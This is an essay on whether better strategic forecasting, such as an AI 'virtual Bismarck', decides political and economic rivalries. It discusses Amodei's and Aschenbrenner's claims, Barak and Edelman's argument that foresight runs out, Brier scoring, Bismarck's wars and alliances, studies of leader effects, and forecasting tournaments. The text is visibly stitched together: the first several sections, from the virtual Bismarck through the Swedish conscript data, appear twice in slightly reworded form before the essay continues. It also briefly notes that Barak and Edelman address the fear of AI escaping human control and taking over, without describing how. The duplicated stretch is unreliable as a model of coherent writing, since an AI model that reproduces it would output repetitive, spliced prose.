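# Does better strategic forecasting decide long political and economic rivalries?

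## The claim about AI strategists and how to test it

Strategic forecasting is the attempt to estimate what rivals, allies and markets will do, early enough for a government or company to act on the estimate. States have long used embassies, spies and analysts for this, and many large companies keep planning departments for the same purpose. A forecast ideally includes a probability, such as a 30% chance that a neighbour will close its border within six months. A side has a forecasting edge if its predictions are more accurate than its rival's. Historians and political scientists have argued for generations about how much such an edge matters. The question now has practical importance because some of the people who build AI expect it to give its owners a very large edge.

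### The virtual Bismarck

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated the expectation in its strongest form in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He defines "powerful AI" as a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One use that worries him is a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a state on geopolitical strategy, named after Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in 1871. He expects such an adviser to make diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic policy substantially more effective.

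Amodei's most alarming claim applies only if a single country's military owned the whole "country of geniuses" and no other country had anything equivalent. In that case, he finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves. They would be "outsmarted at every turn", as mice would be in a war with humans. He argues that countermeasures, such as drones against drones or better cyberdefence, would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so he thinks defence depends on the balance of power in AI. He also doubts that the balance would hold, since each generation of AI can help to build the next and a leader might pull further ahead. The first policy he recommends, refusing to sell China advanced chips and the tools to make them, is a way of tilting that balance.

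In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a state with 100 million virtual geniuses could put 10 million to work on military strategy and another 10 million on intelligence. A country three years behind in AI, he added, might then resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar comparison in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

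These comparisons conflate better weapons with better strategic judgement. The Marines would use rifles to beat the swordsmen, and the coalition beat Iraq with guided munitions, better sensors and better tank sights. Neither needed to know what the enemy was thinking. Hardly anyone doubts that far better weapons will matter if an AI lead produces them. The virtual Bismarck rests on a more contestable claim, that better judgement about what others will do, and about what one's own moves will cause, yields a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage here means a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer prevent the leader from getting its way. History offers plenty of evidence on this claim, because states and firms have often had better advice than their rivals without having better weapons.

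In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination, since that argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Amodei would presumably reply that the lead he has in mind is not marginal. That may be so, but a country would still need factories and allies to turn even a large lead in thinking into military power.

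### Why foresight might run out

The most developed argument against the AI strategist predates Amodei's essays by about three years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written in late 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue against the fear that AI systems might escape human control and take over. Their case rests on a claim about strategy in general, so it also applies to rivalries between states.

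They first divide work by how people can judge it. An engineer designing a bridge or a programmer writing a module has a short-term goal, because other people can inspect the product and test it on its own merits. The head of a company or a country has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is therefore short-term, while choosing a policy to maximise a country's output over a generation is long-term. The distinction is less clear than it seems. One reader commented under the essay that science also depends on long programmes, and cited Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose worth was not at all obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

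Barak and Edelman then claim that extra intelligence improves forecasts less and less as the horizon lengthens until, beyond some point, a brilliant forecaster and a competent one end up with the same rule of thumb. They compare this to weather forecasting. Over a few days, a heavy numerical simulation is much more accurate than a simple rule. Further out, small errors grow, the simulation drifts towards the seasonal average, and eventually it does no better than that average. They expect societies to behave in the same way, because so many people, each hard to predict, react to one another. They call such systems "chaotic", though not in the strict mathematical sense.

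Barak and Edelman therefore distinguish two ways of using AI at the top of an organisation. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and proposes some, with reasons that a person can check. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss because market share will rise. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that has no short justification, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons found only in a vast tree of moves and replies. People would have to follow the strategy blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman think the adviser is plausible and useful, but they see little or no evidence that the second kind of strategy would work in the real world, where the possible moves and replies keep changing. They therefore think a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with a firm run entirely by AI.

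Barak and Edelman draw their human evidence from a Swedish study, *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the careers of men born between 1951 and 1980 to the tests they took for military service at 18 or 19. The cognitive test is scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average. In the table that Barak and Edelman reproduce, doctors average 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. The chief executives, members of parliament and mayors in the table score,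 on average, less than one standard deviation above it.

I find this the weakest part of the essay.

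## The claim about AI strategists and how to test it

Strategic forecasting means estimating what rivals, allies and markets will do, early enough for a government or company to act. States have long paid for embassies, spies and analysts to do this, and many large companies keep planning departments for the same purpose. A forecast is a statement about the future that ideally carries a probability, such as a 30% chance that a neighbour will close its border within six months. A side has a forecasting edge if its predictions are more accurate than its rival's. How much this edge matters is an old question in statecraft and business, and it now has practical importance because some of the people who build AI expect it to give its owners a very large forecasting edge.

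### The virtual Bismarck

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects "powerful AI" to make diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic strategy substantially more effective. He defines powerful AI as a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One of the uses that worry him is advising a state on geopolitical strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in 1871.

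Amodei's most alarming claim in the essay assumes that a single country's military owns the whole "country of geniuses" and that no other country has anything equivalent. In that case, he finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves, because they would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice at war with humans. He thinks countermeasures such as drones against drones or better cyberdefence would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so defence would depend on the balance of power in AI. He also worries that this balance might not hold, since each generation of AI can help to build the next and a leader might pull further ahead. His first policy recommendation, refusing to sell China chips and the tools to make them, would tilt that balance.

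In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that a state with 100 million virtual geniuses could put 10 million to work on military strategy and another 10 million on intelligence. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar comparison in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, and suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

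These comparisons mix the effects of better weapons with those of better judgement. The Marines would beat the swordsmen because they have rifles, and the coalition beat Iraq with guided munitions, better sensors and better tank sights. Neither needed to predict the enemy's decisions. Hardly anyone doubts that far better weapons will matter if an AI lead produces them. The virtual Bismarck involves a different and more contestable claim, that better judgement about what others will do and what one's own moves will cause yields a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer prevent the leader from getting its way. History offers a good deal of evidence on this claim, because states and firms have sometimes known more than their rivals without being stronger.

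Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) how a marginal lead in AI models turns into military domination when the account leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. Amodei would presumably reply that the lead he has in mind is not marginal. He may be right, but a country would still need factories and allies to turn even a large lead in thinking into military domination.

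### Why foresight might run out

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote a detailed argument against the AI strategist in late 2022, about three years before Amodei's essays. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* addresses the fear that AI systems might escape human control and take over, but its argument rests on a general claim about strategy that also applies to rivalries between states.

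They first divide work by how it can be judged. An engineer who designs a bridge, or a programmer who writes a module, has a short-term goal, because other people can evaluate the product on its own merits. The head of a company or a country has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. By this definition, choosing shares to maximise next week's return is short-term work, while choosing a policy to maximise a country's output over a generation is long-term. The distinction is not always clear. One reader objected in a comment under the essay that science also depends on long programmes, and cited Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions, whose usefulness was not obvious until Perelman turned it into a proof.

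Barak and Edelman then claim that extra intelligence improves forecasts less and less as the horizon lengthens. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a heavy numerical simulation is much more accurate than a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as uncertainty grows, until it does no better than the rule. They expect societies to behave the same way because so many people, each hard to predict, react to one another. They call such systems "chaotic", though not in the strict mathematical sense. Beyond some horizon, they therefore expect a brilliant forecaster to end up using the same rule of thumb as a competent one.

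Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways of using AI at the top of an organisation. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and proposes some, with reasons that a person can check. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that has no short justification, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons found only in a vast tree of moves and replies. People would have to follow the strategy blindly until any benefit appeared. Barak and Edelman think the adviser is plausible, but they see little or no evidence that the chief executive's strategies would bring benefits in the real world, which is far less predictable than chess. They therefore think a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete successfully with a firm run entirely by AI.

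Barak and Edelman draw their evidence about human leaders from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the careers of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 to the tests they took for military service at 18 or 19. The cognitive test is scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and each step worth half a standard deviation. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average. In the figures that Barak and Edelman reproduce, doctors average 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average, but the leaders in these figures average less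 than one standard deviation above it.

This is the weakest part of the essay. A job that demands charm, stamina and luck as well as intelligence will go to people who are good on several counts and extraordinary on none. Their average test score will then be modest even if every extra point of intelligence makes them better at the work. Dal Bó and colleagues found such a mixture, with mayors and chief executives scoring higher than academic social scientists on a leadership rating that psychologists gave after an interview. Cognitive scores also rise with responsibility, from 5.8 among heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in the large firms, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence matters less as decisions get bigger. The test gives everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average the top score of 9, so it cannot distinguish a very able conscript from a prodigy,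 but this ceiling explains little of the modest average because 6.7 is well below 9.

Other data on chief executives are similarly mixed. *Chief Executives* (2014), a blog post on a study of Swedish conscripts, puts the heads of large companies about 1 standard deviation above average in cognitive ability and 1.5 in non-cognitive traits. Science Norway quotes a researcher, Knuepfer, who denies that Swedish chief executives form a "cognitive elite", although they are in the top 5% on a combination of traits. American figures are higher. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) presents work by Wai and Rindermann, who found that between 37.5% and 41% of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended an elite school, which likely placed them in the top 1% of ability. Schooling is a rough proxy, since family money also helps people get into elite schools. These data don't show how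 much a strategist well outside the human range could achieve, or whether human history can put any bound on such skill.

Some of the essay's technical premises are out of date. It stated in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. By November 2026, Tillman (2026) was describing long chains of reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning, as the main way AI models had come to use extra computing to produce better answers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that even the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, whereas current systems increasingly help to build their successors. Barak himself, in *State of AI safety* (2026), saw capabilities still improving exponentially early that year.

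One technical concern has held up better. Barak and Edelman point out that a system that learns from rewards gets less feedback as its plans grow longer. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan reaches its reward 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in a war.

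The claim about chaos is about the world an AI has to predict, so it does not depend on the AI of any particular year. But better short-term forecasts could still give a lasting advantage. A navigator with a good five-day forecast, updated every morning, may cross an ocean faster than a rival who has only seasonal averages, though neither can predict the weather thirty days ahead. Similarly, a strategist who judges each crisis a little better might gain an advantage over decades without being able to predict decades ahead. The size of that advantage depends on whether the small gains add up or the rival keeps cancelling them.

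### Scoring a forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Testing that prediction requires a way to score forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

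In a hypothetical example, three analysts forecast whether each of ten border crises will end in war. Five of the crises look tense, and three of those end in war. The other five look quiet, and one of those ends in war.

| Analyst | Chance of war, tense crises | Chance of war, quiet crises | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Careful | 60% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Bold | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

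The steady analyst is well calibrated, because events given a 40% chance happened 40% of the time, but lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The careful analyst has both. The bold analyst separates tense from quiet crises as well as the careful one does, but is overconfident each time, so scores no better than someone who answers 50% to everything.

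A genius could beat 0.20 only if further signs distinguished war from peace and someone could read them. Suppose there are no such signs, and tense crises carry a 60% chance of war and quiet ones 20%. The best expected score for an event of probability p is p × (1 − p), which gives 0.24 for the tense crises, 0.16 for the quiet ones and 0.20 overall. The remaining 0.20 is irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict. Barak and Edelman's argument can be put in these terms. Years in advance, nobody can tell which crises will be tense, so the best attainable score is 0.24, which the steady analyst achieves by knowing only the average.

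Strategic advice also needs causal forecasts, which are harder to score. A causal forecast predicts what an action would change, compared with not taking it, whereas a conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose attacks follow in 40% of the crises in which a government reinforces its border and in 10% of those in which it does not. Conditional forecasts of 40% and 10% would be accurate, but they would not show that reinforcements provoke attacks, because governments send troops when the danger is already plain. If the chance of attack in the reinforced crises would have been 60% without the troops, reinforcement lowered it by 20 percentage points. A ruler deciding whether to send troops needs that causal estimate, which is hard to check because no single crisis shows what happens both with the troops and without them.

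### From accuracy to advantage

Even a better forecast of the right kind may have no value if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose protection against an attack costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100. Protection is then worth buying when the chance of attack is above 20%, because the expected loss without it is more than 20. Intelligence that raises the forecast from 50% to 60% has no value here, because the government would protect itself either way. If intelligence instead raises the forecast from 15% to 25%, the government decides to protect itself, and if 25% is the true chance, it saves 5 on average by spending 20 to avoid an expected loss of 25. Yet if the new forecast is the true chance in each case, both improvements lower the expected Brier score by the same 0.01, because each corrects an error of ten percentage points.

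If protection costs 20 per crisis, following any of the three analysts costs the government 200 over the ten crises. On the steady analyst's advice, it pays for protection every time. On the bold analyst's advice, it pays 100 for protection in the tense crises and loses 100 in the one quiet crisis that ends in war. The careful analyst puts the chance of war in quiet crises at 20%, exactly the threshold for buying protection, and the total is 200 whether or not the government buys it in those crises. If protection costs 30, the total is 300 with the steady analyst and 250 with either the careful or the bold one, so the government does better with the bold analyst, who has the worst Brier score in the table, than with the steady one.

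This assumes that protection prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only half, because the troops arrive late or the enemy strikes somewhere else, the threshold rises from 20% to 40%, and the intelligence that moved the forecast from 15% to 25% no longer changes the decision.

When one side seems to have forecast better than its rival, there are four things to check: whether its forecast was really more accurate, whether the people in charge believed it, whether anyone could act on it with the time, money and forces available, and whether the rival adapted in a way that cancelled the gain. If each of these went a government's way 70% of the time, independently of the others, a lasting gain would follow in only about a quarter of cases. A more intelligent adviser helps most directly with the accuracy of the forecast. Defenders of the strong claim can fairly answer that a virtual Bismarck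 would also argue persuasively, find means that need fewer resources and plan for the rival's reply. Belief, means and adaptation therefore deserve the closest study, because the two camps expect different results there.

Every answer also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The side with better forecasts is often richer or better armed as well, and might have won with worse ones. Luck can also look like foresight. If 64 rulers each take six even gambles, on average one of them wins all six by chance. A successful warning may make the forecast behind it look wrong. If an analyst puts the chance of attack at 80% and the government reinforces the border, which deters the enemy, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64.

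Historians can partly work out what would have happened without a forecast. Documents from before the event can show what leaders planned to do until they received the forecast, and so whether it changed their decision. A rough comparison with a similar state or firm that lacked the forecast can suggest how much the decision affected the outcome. Neither method gives a figure as precise as those in the toy examples. Often historians can say at most that a forecast changed the timing or cost of a war, but probably not who won it.

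## Bismarck, and how much one leader's judgment changes

Otto von Bismarck, whose name Amodei borrowed for his AI strategist, is about as favourable a case as any for the power of strategic judgement. King Wilhelm I of Prussia made him head of government in September 1862, during a quarrel with parliament over army funding. Observers then counted Prussia as the weakest of Europe's five great powers. By 1871 it had beaten two of the others, Austria and France, and united most of Germany under its own king. Bismarck ran the new empire's foreign policy until March 1890.

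### Three wars against isolated opponents

In 1864 Bismarck went to war with Denmark over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies that the Danish king ruled. Denmark had just adopted a constitution that tied Schleswig to the kingdom. This broke an agreement with the great powers and gave Bismarck a legal case that outsiders found hard to oppose. He allied with Austria, Prussia's main rival in Germany. Russia, which he had supported during the Polish rising of 1863, stayed out, and Britain would not fight without a partner on the Continent. Denmark lost both duchies.

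Prussia and Austria soon quarreled over what to do with Schleswig and Holstein, the duchies they had taken from Denmark in 1864, and Bismarck used the quarrel to prepare a war with Austria. He met the French emperor, Napoleon III, at Biarritz in October 1865 and came away expecting France to stay neutral. In April 1866 he signed an alliance with Italy, promising it Venetia, so that Austria would have to fight on two fronts. The war lasted seven weeks. After the victory at Königgrätz, King Wilhelm wanted to take Austrian land as well. Bismarck talked him out of it because he did not want to make a permanent enemy of Austria.

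The war of 1870 began with a dispute over the vacant Spanish throne. Bismarck secretly encouraged a relative of Wilhelm's to stand for it, the French protested, and the candidacy ended within days. The French government then demanded that Wilhelm promise never to support it again. Wilhelm declined, and Bismarck shortened the telegram describing the exchange so that it read like a snub, then gave it to the press. France declared war on 19 July. The declaration made France look like the aggressor and brought the south German states in on Prussia's side, while Austria, Italy, Russia and Britain stayed out. The Germans captured Napoleon III at Sedan in September, and the German princes proclaimed Wilhelm emperor the following January.

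Bismarck fairly clearly forecast better than his opponents. In each war he had to predict what the governments outside it would do, and he was right every time. Napoleon III had expected the war of 1866 to be long and exhausting, which would have let him mediate and gain territory in return. In 1870 his ministers hoped for Austrian and Italian help that never came.

### How far ahead he could see

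Bismarck made modest claims about foresight, at least while he was in office. In February 1869 he wrote to Georg von Werthern, the Prussian envoy in Munich, that violent events would probably bring German unity closer, but that unity was plainly not yet a ripe fruit. He thought arbitrary interference could not speed history up and would only knock the unripe fruit off the tree. The empire came into being less than two years later, so he seems not to have expected it so soon.

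Bismarck is more confident in parts of the memoirs he wrote after his dismissal, where he says he had known that a war with France must come before a united Germany. The letter is better evidence, because he wrote it without knowing the result. But the memoirs also contain his best-known warning about prediction. He wrote that he opposed starting a war merely because one seemed bound to come, since nobody can see the cards of Providence well enough to anticipate history by his own calculation.

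Bismarck kept negotiating with Austria until shortly before the fighting in 1866, and on the eve of the war he told the British ambassador, Lord Loftus, that Prussia might lose. This is closer to acting on a recent short-range forecast than to following a plan for the next thirty years.

He also made serious mistakes. In 1875 he tried to frighten France out of rearming, and a newspaper with links to his government asked whether war was in sight. Russia and Britain warned Germany in response. He did worse at home. He attacked the political influence of the Catholic Church, and the Catholic Centre Party's share of the vote rose from about 19% in 1871 to 28% in 1874. He banned socialist organisations in October 1878, and the socialists' share rose from about 8% in the July 1878 election to 20% in 1890. As an envoy in Frankfurt, St Petersburg and Paris, he had met many of the few dozen people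 on whom diplomacy depended, but elections depended on millions of people he didn't know.

### What Prussia already had

Bismarck's predictions would have achieved little without an army that could win quickly. Wilhelm and his war minister, Albrecht von Roon, had begun to enlarge it before Bismarck took office, and Helmuth von Moltke was already running the general staff. In 1866 Prussian infantrymen could reload their rifles lying down, while the Austrians had to stand. Moltke had five railway lines to bring his troops to the frontier, and the Austrians had one. In 1870 the Germans moved some 460,000 men to the French border in about eighteen days, roughly twice as many as France had there. A customs union dating from 1834 had also tied most of the smaller German states to Prussia's economy and left Austria outside.

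Bismarck protected one of these things, the larger army, but created none of them. From 1862 to 1866 he collected taxes and paid for the army without a budget approved by parliament. A more timid minister might have given way to parliament.

A rough comparison is Prussia's attempt in 1850 to form a union of German states under its leadership. It backed down when Austria, with Russian support, threatened war. By 1866 Prussia had a better army and better railways, but Russia also no longer supported Austria, because it had not forgiven Austria for siding against it in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856. Bismarck did not cause that breach, though he exploited it with great skill.

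Bismarck was also lucky in smaller ways. A student shot at him at close range in Berlin in May 1866 and barely hurt him. At Königgrätz, the outcome was in doubt until a second Prussian army reached the field in the afternoon. His rivals also helped him. Austria could have tried to buy Italy off with Venetia long before the war, but offered it only after Italy had committed itself to Prussia. If France had settled for the end of the Spanish candidacy in 1870, it would have won a diplomatic victory without giving Bismarck his war.

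Prussia would probably have gained influence in Germany under any competent minister, given its army and its economy. Bismarck plausibly deserves credit for fighting Prussia's enemies one at a time and ending each war before anyone else joined in. This mattered a great deal, because Prussia might well have lost a war against Austria and France together.

### The alliances and the dismissal

The victory of 1871 created the problem that occupied Bismarck for the rest of his career. Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine, so France had a lasting reason to want revenge and would look for allies. In a memorandum he dictated at Bad Kissingen in 1877, Bismarck described the situation he wanted. Every power except France would need Germany, and their relations with one another would keep them from combining against it.

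He pursued this through a series of agreements. The League of the Three Emperors (1873) joined Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, but Austria and Russia kept quarrelling over the Balkans. In 1879 Germany and Austria promised to help each other if Russia attacked, and Italy joined them in 1882. In 1887, after the league had broken down for good, Bismarck signed the secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia. Each side would stay neutral if the other went to war with a third great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria. The promises to Austria and Russia were just about compatible, but only if all sides could agree on which country was the attacker.

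The political scientists Byman and Pollack, in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001), credit the peace of 1871 to 1890 to Bismarck's "sheer force of genius" and blame its collapse on Kaiser Wilhelm II. They admit that they chose "easy" cases, in which the leader's influence is obvious, because they wanted to generate hypotheses, not test them. Their dates are open to objection because the great powers of Europe kept the peace among themselves for 19 years under Bismarck's system and for another 24 after his fall.

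Bismarck's alliance system collapsed quickly. Wilhelm I died in 1888, his son reigned for only 99 days, and his grandson Wilhelm II, who was 29, wanted to rule for himself. He dismissed Bismarck in March 1890. The Russians offered to renew the Reinsurance Treaty, but the new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, and his officials thought it clashed with Germany's obligations to Austria, and they let it lapse that June. France and Russia drafted a military convention in 1892 and had a binding alliance by early 1894. Germany now faced the prospect of the two-front war that Bismarck had spent two decades trying to prevent.

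It is harder to say how much of this followed from the dismissal. The treaty had left Russia free to help France against a German attack. Bismarck himself had also damaged relations with Russia in 1887, when he stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. The Russians began borrowing in Paris instead, which gave France and Russia a common interest before Bismarck left office. Renewing the treaty would probably have delayed their alliance but might not have prevented it.

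The episode shows how fragile an advantage is when it depends on one adviser. Bismarck's forecasts were no worse after his dismissal in March 1890 than before it, but Wilhelm II had stopped listening to him. Only a handful of officials knew that the Reinsurance Treaty existed, and those who inherited it did not believe they could manage its contradictions. Bismarck's influence had depended on the trust of Wilhelm I, who died in 1888 at the age of 90. Even under him, Bismarck sometimes had to threaten to resign to get his way, as he did over the Austrian alliance in 1879.

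### What happens when leaders die

Writers choose Bismarck as an example because he succeeded, so his career cannot show how much leaders matter in general. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because such deaths don't depend on the state of the economy. Voters and plotters often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, so a recovery after an ordinary change of leader may have come anyway.

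Jones and Olken found 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 and had usable growth figures for 57 of them. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the year of death with the five years after it. Growth did not rise or fall on average, which makes sense, since a new leader may be better or worse than the last. But the variance of the changes was about 31% higher than normal fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, a result that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time on one of their tests and 2% on the other. When they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared.

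They estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make an economy roughly 16% larger after a decade. The estimate for autocrats, based on 29 deaths, is 2.1 points. They detected no effect for democratic leaders, based on 22 deaths. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them, though these groups are small. They also looked for changes in war and civil conflict and found none. Wars are so rare that 57 deaths could easily fail to reveal an effect, so this result is little evidence about how much a leader like Bismarck matters in war and diplomacy.

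A leader's sudden death may also disrupt the government, and that disruption could be mistaken for the effect of the new leader. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, raise this objection and use a method that is less exposed to it. They included all leaders, however they left office, and shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served. The real order fitted the growth figures better than all but three of 1,000 shuffled ones. They estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They too find that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality corresponds to 1.5 percentage points of growth, and they too find little evidence of an effect in democracies. If elections reliably produce leaders of similar quality, replacing one with another will change little, so the result for democracies does not show that anyone could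 do the job.

So leaders seem to matter, but it is hard to tell which ones. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much each of 646 leaders who had served at least three years contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish the contributions of only 44, about 7%, from zero. Most contributions are hard to detect because growth is noisy. The estimates imply that leaders differ by about 1.3 points of growth a year (one standard deviation), while luck and other events move growth by about 4.6 points from one year to the next. Averaged over a five-year term, that noise is about 2 points, still larger than the typical difference between leaders.

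Average growth during a leader's time in office is therefore a nearly useless measure. In simulations, Easterly and Pennings found that it gave errors about twice as large as assuming that every leader was the same. Their own ranking puts Seretse Khama of Botswana first, as one might expect, but it also has some odd results. Deng Xiaoping is not among the 44, because Chinese growth was volatile and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon appear among the harmful leaders, partly because Europe was growing faster at the time. Autocrats are not over-represented among the 44, since growth in autocracies is noisier. In the version published in 2025, they calculated uncertainty differently and reached much the same conclusions.

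This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, whose estimate of the overall spread is similar. But if decades of growth data rarely identify a good leader in hindsight, a government could employ a strategist as brilliant as Bismarck for years without being able to prove the strategist's skill from results.

Growth is also different from the conquests and alliances that made Bismarck famous. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) comes closer to these by studying 339 European monarchs who reigned between about 1000 and 1800. It uses ratings of each monarch's ability that the historian Frederick Adams Woods compiled in the early twentieth century. Since a historian may call a king clever because his country prospered, the study uses inbreeding as a cause of ability that didn't depend on the country's success. Royal families married their relatives for generations without knowing the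 harm it did, and Carlos II of Spain was as inbred as a child of two siblings. The crown passed to the heir whether or not he was fit to rule.

Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a monarch's ability led to a 16% gain in territory during their reign. More capable monarchs took part in fewer international wars and won a larger share of their battles, which fits Bismarck rather well. Ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies restrained the monarch.

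These results are stronger evidence for the value of avoiding bad rulers than for the value of finding geniuses. The variation that Ottinger and Voigtländer use comes from the damage done by inbreeding, so it cannot show how much more a brilliant king would have gained than a competent one. Some of the most dramatic changes in Jones and Olken's data also came when a disastrous leader's rule ended. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4% after his death. "Quality" in such studies covers a leader's aims and temperament as well as judgement, and nobody has isolated the part due to foresight.

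Bismarck worked under the conditions in which these studies find the largest effects. Parliament could not remove him, he needed to persuade only the king, and he had an army that could act on a correct prediction within weeks. Denmark in 1864 had fewer than three million people and faced Prussia and Austria together. A Danish leader with Bismarck's judgment could hardly have won the war, but he might have kept part of Schleswig by dropping the new constitution or by accepting the partition that the Danes rejected at a conference in London that spring.

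## Forecasting tournaments and intelligence analysts

Forecasting tournaments isolate foresight better than studies of national leaders do, because they put the same questions to many people and score the answers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known one from 2011 to 2015, after a report from the National Academy of Sciences urged the services to track how accurate their forecasts were. Five research teams competed to find the best way to collect and combine predictions about world politics. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

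### How the tournament worked

IARPA chose the questions and tried to word them so that nobody could dispute the answer. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Another concerned a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers during that time.

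Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined the project's first two years. They followed 743 volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts each. Together the volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. All had a university degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, so they were not representative of the public. The project paid them a few hundred dollars, regardless of their accuracy.

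Mellers and her co-authors used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. It runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is double the usual score. The volunteers averaged 0.30, while someone who gave every possible answer equal probability would have scored 0.53. These scores are roughly 0.15 and 0.27 on the usual scale.

Some people were consistently better forecasters than others. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining 174 questions, the best group stayed ahead of the worst by about half a standard deviation, a gap that would have disappeared if the early lead had been luck.

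### What training, teams and selection added

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. In the first year, some received a short course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of wishful thinking. Others learned to imagine alternative scenarios, and the rest had no training. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and some joined online teams of about 15 who shared articles and criticised one another's reasons. The course in probability and the teams worked best, so the project kept only those for the second year.

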